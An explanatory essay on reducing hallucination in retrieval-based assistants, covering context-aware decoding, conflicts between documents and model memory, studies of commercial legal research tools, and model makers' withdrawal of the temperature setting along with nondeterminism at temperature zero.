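Another way to give the document more influence is to change the scores used to choose the next token. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, context-aware decoding. The paper illustrates the problem with an early Llama model that received a text listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answered "Two" when asked how many times Argentina had won.

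The software runs the model twice at each step, once with the document and once without it, and combines the two scores for each token:

adjusted score = (1 + a) × score with the document - a × score without it

The number a controls the strength of the adjustment, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. The formula can also be written as

adjusted score = score with the document + a × (score with the document - score without it)

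so each token gets a bonus in proportion to how much the document raised its score. A token that was already likely from memory gains little.

Suppose an employee asks how much notice to give before resigning. The handbook requires four weeks, but the model has learned from many other texts that two weeks is usual. Let a be 0.5, and let each answer be a single token.

| Answer | Score with the document | Score without it | Adjusted score |
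|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks (handbook) | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 × 2.0 - 0.5 × 0.0 = 3.0 |
| Two weeks (memory) | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 × 2.4 - 0.5 × 2.0 = 2.6 |

With ordinary decoding, the remembered answer scores 0.4 higher than the handbook's answer, even with the handbook in the context. The handbook raised the score of its own answer by 2.0 and that of the remembered answer by only 0.4. The adjustment favors the answer whose score rose more, and any a above 0.25 puts the handbook's answer ahead.

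No change of temperature can do this, because temperature divides both scores by the same number. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of the handbook's answer is:

| Temperature | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 88% |
| 0 | never | always |

Lowering the temperature works against the handbook in the middle column and for it in the right-hand one.

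Shi and colleagues tested the method on questions with a supporting document, and on the same questions with the right name in the document replaced by a random false one. They compared it with greedy decoding, so the baseline used both remedies. The table gives the share of answers that matched the document.

| Model | Original document, greedy | Original document, adjusted | False name, greedy | False name, adjusted |
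|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 23.8% | 34.0% | 9.6% | 37.7% |
| OPT 30B | 29.4% | 35.5% | 14.7% | 29.0% |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 22.8% | 32.1% | 16.1% | 36.8% |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 85.5% | 82.5% | 73.0% | 77.1% |

With greedy decoding and a document that contradicted what it had learned, LLaMA 30B gave the document's answer less than a tenth of the time. The adjustment roughly quadrupled that share. Unlike the first three models, FLAN-T5 had been trained to follow instructions, and it already kept to the document in most cases. The adjustment therefore raised its score by only four points with the false names and lowered it by three with the original documents. Present-day chat models are more like FLAN-T5 in this respect, so they would probably gain less than the headline results suggest.

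The method also improved agreement with the source in tests on summaries, where the researchers set a at 0.5. For summaries of news articles, LLaMA 30B's score on one automatic measure of factual consistency rose from 76.8 to 87.8.

The method roughly doubles the computation and needs the model's full token scores, which firms can get from a model they run themselves but seldom from a vendor's service. It also boosts any token the passage makes more likely, including a number that answers a different question. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) proposes a variant meant to keep the adjustment from spoiling answers that were fine without it.

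### Deciding how far to obey the text

In the tests with false names, Shi and colleagues counted the false name as the correct answer. This makes sense as a measure of faithfulness, but it means that LLaMA's improvement from 9.6% to 37.7% is also a nearly fourfold increase in how often it repeated a false statement. The formula doesn't account for whether the document is true. If the handbook's "four weeks" is a misprint and two weeks is correct, applying the formula to the same scores changes a right answer into a wrong one.

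Whether stricter obedience pays depends on how often the documents are right when they conflict with the model's memory. The *ClashEval* figures allow a rough calculation for conflicts in which one of the two is right. If the documents are right in a share d of these conflicts, a model that always followed them would be right in a share d too. GPT-4o's accuracy would be

0.903d + 0.327(1 - d)

where 0.327 is how often it kept a correct memory in spite of a wrong document. For Claude Opus, the two numbers are 0.901 and 0.585.

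| Conflicts in which the document is right | Always follow the document | GPT-4o | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 62% | 74% |
| 80% | 80% | 79% | 84% |
| 95% | 95% | 87% | 89% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 90% |

Always following the documents would be more accurate than GPT-4o's mix of following and rejecting them if the documents are right in more than about 77% of the cases where they conflict with what the model learned. For Claude Opus, which was better at rejecting false text, the threshold is about 86%. This assumes that real errors resemble the altered documents in the test, and that a model could follow every document without misreading it.

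Making a model less likely to follow documents prevents some errors but causes others. Wu and colleagues tested a correction that compares the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, each relative to its usual confidence in that situation, and keeps the answer with the higher relative confidence. For GPT-4o, this cut the rate of adopting a wrong document's answer from 61% to about 21%, but raised the rate of keeping a wrong remembered answer when the document was correct from 4% to about 17%. (They report these as shares of all conflicts, half of them with a wrong document, so the figures here are doubled.) At these rates, a firm whose documents are right in 95 of 100 conflicts would avoid about two errors with the correction and add about 12.

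When a model answers questions about a firm's own leave policy, its training data is of little use because it covers only what is usual elsewhere. It makes sense for the model to follow the firm's handbook strictly, so the firm has to prevent false answers by keeping the handbook correct. A hospital assistant is different, because the model may well have learned the right dose of a drug from many sources while the note it is given contains a mistake.

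An assistant could also give the document's figure and say that it looks unusual, so that a person can check it, instead of settling the conflict silently. The experiment with invented medical terms counted flagging a detail as doubtful as a success, and GPT-5's response to a single line of caution suggests that a model can flag doubtful details far more often than it does by default.

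## Legal research tools sold as free of hallucination

A legal database has to keep court decisions even after later courts have overturned them, whereas a firm can correct its own handbook. In 2023 companies nonetheless began selling research tools that retrieve from such databases, promising that retrieval prevents hallucination. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) report that three of these tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of legal questions in spring 2024, compared with 43% for GPT-4 with no documents.

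LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its tool Lexis+ AI. An official at Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival database Westlaw, said the company avoids hallucinations "by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, wrote that its assistant "does not make up facts". Magesh and colleagues found that the vendors gave no clear evidence for any of these claims.

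The researchers tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Lexis+ AI and the Westlaw tool search cases, statutes and regulations, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides and articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers. The Westlaw tool appears to run on GPT-4. The researchers ran it between 23 and 27 May 2024 and the other systems between 22 March and 22 April. They could not tell what temperature the commercial tools used, so they tested retrieval but not its combination with near-zero temperature.

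The researchers registered their 202 questions publicly before the test, which kept them from choosing questions that the tools had already got wrong. They graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, agreed with 85% of them in a sample of 48 answers.

| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
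| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, no documents | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Practical Law hallucinated equally often, but Practical Law gave complete answers to only about a third of the questions. When the two Thomson Reuters tools, Practical Law and Westlaw, did answer, they were hardly more reliable than GPT-4. GPT-4 gave 98 accurate answers, and the Westlaw tool gave 85.

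The comparison may be slightly unfair to GPT-4, because its prompt asked for case citations and told it not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which discourages it from declining to answer.

The share of hallucinated answers also depended on the type of question:

| Type of question | Questions | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | 20% | 34% | 14% | 43% |
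| Law of a particular place or time | 70 | 19% | 41% | 26% | 49% |
| False premise | 22 | 18% | 23% | 5% | 9% |
| Facts about a case | 30 | 3% | 17% | 13% | 57% |

The legal tools had their largest advantage on facts about cases, partly because they declined to answer some questions. On ten questions about who wrote a court opinion, GPT-4 hallucinated nine times and the Westlaw tool never did, but it gave only one complete answer. On 20 questions about well-established rules, such as the four factors of fair use in copyright law, GPT-4 hallucinated once and the Westlaw tool nine times. Such rules appear many times in a general model's training data, so retrieval adds little and can bring in material that the model then misreports.

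### What the study counts as a hallucination

An answer counts as hallucinated if it contains any false statement, or if it cites a source that does not support the claim or does not apply. If a user asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, "Yes" with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that established the right, is accurate. "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is a hallucination, even though the statement is true and the case is real. HalluHard calls this a content failure. "Yes" with no citation counts as incomplete rather than hallucinated.

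The definition is stricter than faithfulness. An answer can repeat a retrieved passage exactly and still fail, because the passage comes from the wrong state or from a ruling that no longer holds.

LexisNexis promises only that a linked citation leads to a real document. By that standard, Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate would be close to zero. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* on every question would also meet it. They also mention a user's 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases decided in 2025.

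As in Vectara's test of summaries, long answers are at a disadvantage. The Westlaw tool's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If both tools made errors at the same rate per word, Lexis+ AI's 21% error rate for complete answers would rise to about 31% at Westlaw's length. The Westlaw tool's actual rate was 44%, so length would explain a little under half of the gap.

### Three errors and where they arose

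One question was about the definition of the moral wrong doctrine, which concerns defendants who misunderstood the facts but whose acts were still morally wrong. Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, a legal term with a different meaning. The search apparently retrieved that source because the two phrases are similar, and even an answer faithful to it would have given the wrong definition.

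In another answer, Lexis+ AI wrote that police may make a limited search of a car when the driver can't produce identification. It gave a California case, *Arturo D.*, as the authority and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned *Arturo D.* The search had therefore found the current law. Courts usually describe a rule before rejecting it, and the model apparently mistook the description of the old rule for the court's decision. The error then occurred in writing the answer, unless the tool gave the model only the part of *Lopez* that describes the old rule. Outsiders can't rule this out, because the tools list the documents they retrieve but not the exact passages the model receives.

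In the third example, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It retrieved *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure order from 2010, probably because the plaintiff's name was William Luther and the short text used the word "judge" nine times. The model credited the order to Wilgarten, although its summary later mentioned "Judge Ellis's decision". Judge Brinkema had actually written it. The search failed first, but the model could have detected that the order never mentioned Wilgarten.

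Magesh and colleagues blamed such acceptance of a false premise for only 6% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and none of Westlaw's. They traced 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations to poor retrieval and 28% to faulty reasoning. For Westlaw, the figures were 20% and 61%. An error could have several causes. In one Westlaw error, the tool said a court had recognised players' rights to their creations in the game *Second Life*, but the cited passage only described an announcement by the game's maker. Better search would therefore probably help Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw.

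Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overturned case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it writes the text first, then adds citations, leaving out cases that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, this safeguard made some errors harder to catch, because the claims most likely to be false were the ones without a source to check.

### Testing each component separately

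Researchers who build their own system can see what reaches the model. In *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, Kim and Lee (2025), from the Korean university KAIST, tested all 12 combinations of three search methods, two ranking models and two language models. They used 1,039 questions that citizens had sent to South Korea's finance ministry, mostly about taxes and other economic rules, and compared the answers with those of government experts. The models received the 20 highest-ranked passages and ran at a temperature of 0.1, so the study used both remedies.

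GPT-4o judged each answer twice, with the order of the two texts reversed the second time. The ranges cover the six combinations of search and ranking.

| Model | Conclusion and reasoning match the expert's | Neither matches | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no documents | 10.4% | 48.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o, with retrieval | 12.5% to 13.8% | 41.2% to 43.4% | 43.2% to 46.3% |
| EXAONE 3.5, no documents | 9.5% | 58.6% | 31.9% |
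| EXAONE 3.5, with retrieval | 11.3% to 14.4% | 24.2% to 28.0% | 60.0% to 61.5% |

Retrieval more than halved the rate of clearly wrong answers for EXAONE, a Korean open-weight model. But most of the answers that were no longer clearly wrong were inconclusive, meaning the judge's two verdicts differed. EXAONE also reached the expert's conclusion less often with documents (between 14.4% and 18.2% of the time) than without them (20.6%). Retrieval helped GPT-4o slightly but more consistently.

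The search was the weakest component. For 52% to 56% of the questions, none of the laws the expert had cited appeared among the first 200 results. Kim and Lee explain that citizens describe their situations in everyday words, which don't resemble the language of statutes.

Yet the judge attributed only about 27% of GPT-4o's errors to retrieval and about 72% to misinterpretation, which is hard to reconcile with so many failed searches. The judge was given the question and the two answers but not the retrieved passages, so it could not distinguish cases where the model misread the right law from cases where the model never received it. The split is therefore weak evidence that most of the errors arose at the writing stage.

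Kim and Lee mainly conclude that good ranking helps and that wider retrieval can do harm. Their results give some support to the claim about ranking. In all six combinations with GPT-4o, questions for which the relevant laws ranked higher had significantly fewer wrong answers. But some questions may be easier both to find laws for and to answer. When the researchers trained the ranking model on legal questions, its score with keyword search rose from 0.14 to 0.21, while GPT-4o's share of correct answers went from 13.8% to 13.4%.

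The second half is doubtful. Kim and Lee measured breadth by how many relevant laws appeared in the first 200 results, but the model always received 20 passages, so they never tested whether more context does harm. Only four of the 36 statistical tests on this measure were significant at the usual threshold, and chance alone would produce about two. Kim and Lee describe their results as associations and acknowledge that so many comparisons risk false positives.

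### The vendors' replies

The first version of Magesh and colleagues' study, from May 2024, did not include the Westlaw tool. According to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), Thomson Reuters then complained that the researchers had used Practical Law for research it was not meant for, and Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that the company had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool.

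The study had also quoted Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, as saying that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". Dahn had been talking about the tool that the researchers had not tested. A law firm's knowledge officer put one of the study's trick questions to that tool, asking why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, and it correctly answered that Ginsburg had not dissented. Practical Law had accepted the premise. (The researchers had run this example as a trial and left it out of their counts.)

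The objection to the choice of product was fair. Thomson Reuters then granted access to the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as Practical Law but also answered many more questions.

In a reply to the updated study, Thomson Reuters said its own tests had found an accuracy of about 90%. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a third settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study included types of question that customers rarely ask. In the study's published counts, excluding the questions about false premises and facts of cases, which look least like ordinary research, raises the Westlaw tool's hallucination rate from 33% to 37% and leaves its accuracy at only 45%. Unusual question types therefore can't explain much of the difference between the company's results and the study's, unless customers also rarely ask about things like recent changes in the law.

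Some of the disagreement is about what "hallucination" means. In the same interview, Dahn explained the "nearly zero" figure by saying that made-up case names and statutes had become uncommon, which is a much narrower claim than saying that the answers are accurate. Dahn (2024) later proposed the term "errors" in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, because many people take "hallucination" to mean only fabrication.

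LexisNexis told Legal Dive that its own data suggested a much lower rate, and that a new version released in late April 2024 addressed many of the problems. Magesh and colleagues accept that their results don't cover that version. Although LexisNexis disputed the rate, its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* promotes the study's finding that the company's tool outperformed a competing product, Practical Law.

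### Later tests and the gap with general models

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that these results describe old products. Newer tests suggest that specialist tools have lost much of their lead over general assistants, but these tests measure different things.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested ChatGPT and three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 US legal research questions. All four scored higher than a group of lawyers and within four points of one another, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Accuracy made up half of the score, and an answer with any incorrect element was not supposed to count as accurate. Alexi's press release on Business Wire reports that Alexi was 80% accurate, against 71% for the lawyers, and was 8% more likely than ChatGPT to cite valid primary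 law.

ChatGPT could search the web by 2025, so it too could retrieve documents, and the near-tie doesn't show that retrieval has stopped mattering. The test also left out the products that Magesh and colleagues examined. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. If vendors withhold poor results, the published ones will overstate how well the market as a whole performs.

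*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Ouyang and Hariri, March 2026) tested Westlaw and Lexis+ AI on a harder task, statutory surveys, which collect the law on one point from many jurisdictions. Westlaw's survey tool was 58% accurate and Lexis+ AI's was 64% accurate, both worse than a standard retrieval system. Errors included missing provisions, misreading exceptions and confusing related legal concepts. These figures measure accuracy on a different task, so they can't show whether either company's hallucination rate has changed since 2024.

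Giving a tool a small set of relevant documents doesn't solve the problem either. In a trial described in *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders put 100 questions to NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering from a user's own documents. It had a small set of relevant briefs, but 66% of its answers had problems. The problems included missing the legal nuance of a question, so the share of answers with false statements was probably lower.

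In 2024, the best legal tool hallucinated well under half as often as a general model without retrieved documents. By late 2025, ChatGPT performed about as well as three smaller specialist tools. None of the later tests compares the current Lexis and Westlaw research assistants with a current general model on the same questions, so it is unclear whether the two largest vendors still have any lead.

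## Model makers withdraw the temperature setting

Magesh and colleagues could not tell what temperature the commercial legal tools used. Firms that build their own assistants used to choose the temperature, but by late 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had withdrawn that option on most of their leading models. If a firm moved Microsoft's handbook sample to Claude Opus 5 and kept the temperature of 0.3, every question would return an error. The setting would have no effect on Gemini 3.6 Flash.

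### What developers can still set

| Model | Temperature setting |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 | Any value other than the default returns an error |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Developers have to leave it out; some values return an error |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Adjustable at launch, but Google advised keeping it at 1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | No effect |
| Gemini 4 Neon, Hydrogen, Carbon and Argon | Google tells developers to remove it |
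| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Not available |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Available only with reasoning switched off |

Anthropic has rejected other temperature values since Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and the rule also covers top-p sampling. For Anthropic's newest models, the *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit both settings. It describes Fable 5.2's programming interface as the same as Opus 5.5's, so Opus 5.5 very probably has the same restriction.

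Developers who reach a model through another company may not notice the change. OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* explains that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores a temperature sent through the service. The developer's program runs normally, so the developer may still believe that the temperature is zero.

Google withdrew the setting in stages. In November 2025, the *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended a temperature of 1 and warned that lower values could cause looping or worse performance, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning. Google (2026) declared the setting obsolete on 21 July 2026, when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite. Those two models ignore the setting, and Google announced that later generations would reject it with an error.

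For Gemini 4, Google's migration checklist tells developers to remove temperature from their requests. The checklist mentions errors for some other outdated settings but not for this one, so it leaves open whether a Gemini 4 model rejects the request or just ignores the value. (The same page still suggests experimenting with sampling settings, presumably a leftover from older models.)

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the temperature setting whenever a model reasons before answering, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always do. Developers can still set a low temperature on three of the other models if they turn reasoning off. The guide covers GPT-6 and 6.1 but not the newer GPT-6.2.

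OpenAI's rule also removes access to token probabilities, which some hallucination detectors need. Checks that compare several sampled answers still work, because the default temperature lets the answers vary.

### The makers' reasons and outside guesses

Google gives a reason alongside its rules, while Anthropic and OpenAI state theirs without one. Google's launch guide for Gemini 3 said that the model's reasoning is "optimized for the default setting", and Google later wrote that the model "manages its own sampling for optimal results". The second phrase could mean that the software adjusts the temperature as it runs, or only that Google has fixed the temperature at a value that works well.

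Google cited reasoning quality and loops as its reasons and did not mention hallucination. The withdrawal is therefore not evidence that low temperatures make models hallucinate more, although it shows that Google no longer considers them a safe default for factual work.

Developers have offered several other explanations. One is that training a model with particular sampling settings makes it brittle when those settings change, which is close to what Google says. Another is that makers want to stop rivals from training models on greedy outputs. A third is that some hidden watermarks depend on random sampling, so text written at T = 0 couldn't carry them. The makers have not confirmed any of these explanations in their guides.

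Google recommends giving the model instructions with explicit rules for the task instead of setting a low temperature. Such rules can make one answer much more likely, but they can't guarantee the same answer every time, because the software still draws tokens at random.

Google warns in its prompting advice for Gemini 3 that a blanket instruction such as "do not infer" can stop the model from doing simple arithmetic or combining facts from different parts of a document. Suppose the handbook grants 25 days of leave and an employee who has taken 12 asks how many are left. A model told not to infer might refuse to answer, because no passage contains the number 13. Google suggests telling the model instead to calculate and deduce using only the supplied text.

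For cases where the context must be the only source of truth, the same advice includes a much stricter prompt, which does forbid inference and tells the model to say the information is unavailable unless the text gives the exact answer. A firm has to choose between the two prompts, and the stricter one will probably make the model refuse more answerable questions.

### Why long reasoning may need some randomness

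A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so greedy decoding has far more chances to go wrong. Suppose one token in 100,000 starts an endless loop of the kind Roig counted. A 200-token answer would then have a 0.2% chance of looping, and 20,000 tokens of reasoning would have an 18% chance.

Greedy decoding may also remove useful steps that are individually unlikely. Suppose that at the start of each sentence of its reasoning, a model writes "Wait" and checks its work with a probability of 5%, and otherwise carries on. Over 100 sentences, treating each as a choice between those two options:

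| Temperature | Chance of at least one check |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.5% |
| 0 | none |

At T = 1 the model almost always checks itself at some point, even though carrying on is more likely than checking at every sentence. A low temperature almost eliminates these checks.

Training makes this problem worse. Developers commonly train reasoning models by sampling many solutions with some randomness and rewarding those that end in a correct answer. The model learns to reach correct answers through reasoning that includes occasional checks and changes of direction, which it no longer makes at a temperature near zero.

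This account fits Google's warning, which came without figures. But in the HalluHard test, GLM-4.7-thinking hallucinated about equally often at T = 0 and T = 1, even though it reasoned before answering. That test covered knowledge and citations, while Google's warning is mainly about complex mathematics and reasoning, so the result and the warning could both be correct.

### Developers who prefer low settings

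Some developers report that Gemini works better below the temperature of 1 that Google recommends. A post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, describes using that model to make small changes to existing programs. At 1, the model also removed logging code, moved parts of the screen and introduced bugs. At 0.3, the developer got "far better results" and fewer unrequested changes.

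That is one person's experience, without counts, but it is plausible. If the model's most probable choice at each step is to leave the rest of the program alone, a low temperature will prevent many of the unrequested edits. Running the same tasks several times at both settings and counting those edits would show whether this is true for a given model.

A user in another thread, *[Gemini 3.5 Flash] Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*, says that longer contexts need lower temperatures. Roig's results on this are mixed. With 200,000 tokens of documents, GLM 4.6 was more accurate at 0.4 than at 1, but it also got stuck in loops far more often.

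The longest complaint, *[Constructive Feedback] About Gemini 3.6 API Changes*, lists tasks that its author thinks depend on the setting. Customer service needs consistent wording, data extraction needs output that other software can read, and scientific papers need settings that others can repeat. The author also says that safety researchers want to see how a model behaves across a range of temperatures, and asks Google for three to six months' notice of such changes and full control for paying customers.

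The post overstates how unusual Google is by describing Gemini as the only major service without control over sampling. It lists Claude Opus 4.8 as allowing full control, but Opus 4.8 must have restricted temperature too. Anthropic rejects non-default temperatures on both Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and neither of the two breaking changes it lists for developers moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 involves sampling.

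Claude users had raised a similar objection months earlier. *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* sought a replacement for T = 0 in tasks that needed "deterministic-ish" output. The qualifier is accurate because T = 0 never guaranteed identical answers from a shared server.

### Different answers at temperature zero

Greedy decoding should give the same text for the same prompt, but the scores change slightly from one request to the next. This happens because computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions.

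Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real systems keep more digits, but a language model performs very many such sums for every token.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that the parallel cores of graphics processors (GPUs) aren't the main cause of the changing order. Many engineers had blamed the cores because they may finish in a different order each time. But the company repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time.

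The order of addition changes because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size the users cannot see. In a large batch, each core can work out whole sums by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a sum between several cores and adds up the parts afterwards. The handbook assistant may therefore compute differently rounded scores for the same question on a busy morning and a quiet evening.

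The rounding differences are tiny, and they matter only when two tokens are almost tied. Suppose the leading token's score is 0.001 higher than the next one's, and different rounding puts it 0.001 lower. At T = 1, this lowers the token's probability by 0.05 percentage points, which no user would notice, but at T = 0 the model picks the other token instead. It then generates every later token from a different text, so the two answers can end up very different.

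Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving the open-weight model Qwen3 235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at T = 0. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, after Feynman's date of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

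Both continuations are correct, because Queens is part of New York City. At least 72 of the 80 versions shared the Queens wording and diverged later, so many more near-ties must have occurred after that point.

The company's fix makes the software add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. This required new versions of normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. In attention, the usual method might divide 1,000 items into four groups of 250 to keep the cores busy, and divide them differently when the load changes. The new method always uses a fixed group size, such as 256, which gives three full groups and a remainder of 232. With the fix, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

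It also made the server slower. On a test of 1,000 short answers from a smaller Qwen model on a single GPU:

| Software | Time |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26 seconds |
| First version of the fix | 55 seconds |
| With improved attention | 42 seconds |

The better version still took about 60% longer than the standard software, though the company had put little effort into making it faster. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the makers of SGLang, a widely used open-source server, built their own deterministic mode on this work.

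The fix doesn't cover changes in hardware or software version. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS 2025) found that the number and type of GPUs also change greedy outputs. The problem was worst in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can change the line of reasoning and affect accuracy. Rounding could partly explain why Roig found different fabrication rates for one model at T = 0 on two servers with the same hardware.

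Fixing the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws, does not guarantee identical answers from a vendor's service either. Google's *Content generation parameters* promises only a "best effort" at repeating a response. On a server with the batch fix, a fixed seed should make answers repeatable at T = 1 as well as at T = 0, so a firm that runs its own model could get repeatable answers without choosing a low temperature.

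### What a low temperature is still useful for

Firms can still use a low temperature with open-weight models, because the sampling software runs on their own machines. Some vendors also allow low temperatures. One user who replied to the forum complaint about Gemini 3.6 reports moving to the Chinese model GLM 5.2 because it still accepts the setting.

Testing is a good reason to set T = 0. Suppose a firm changes how its assistant splits the handbook into chunks and wants to know which of 200 test answers change. At T = 1, many answers would differ by chance, so the firm would have to run each question several times to see the effect of the new chunks. At T = 0, most of the differences come from the new chunks, especially if the server also has the batch fix. But the test results are for the assistant at T = 0, so the firm should either give its staff that setting or repeat the test at the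 setting they will use.

A near-zero temperature can also help researchers make their results reproducible, as long as they record the hardware and software they used. If a model no longer accepts a temperature setting, they can run each question many times and report the spread of results.

A low temperature can also help when another program has to read the output, since one stray word may cause an error. But the benefit may be small, because the share of usable answers in the clinical-trial test by Windisch and colleagues barely changed between temperatures of 0 and 1.5.

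Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* recommends a structured schema where the temperature no longer has any effect. The schema defines the fields an answer must contain and the type of value in each, which controls the format more directly than a low temperature does. For the question about notice before parental leave, a schema can require a whole number of weeks, but it can't make the model take that number from the handbook. If the schema has no option for "not stated", it may even lead the model to invent a number.
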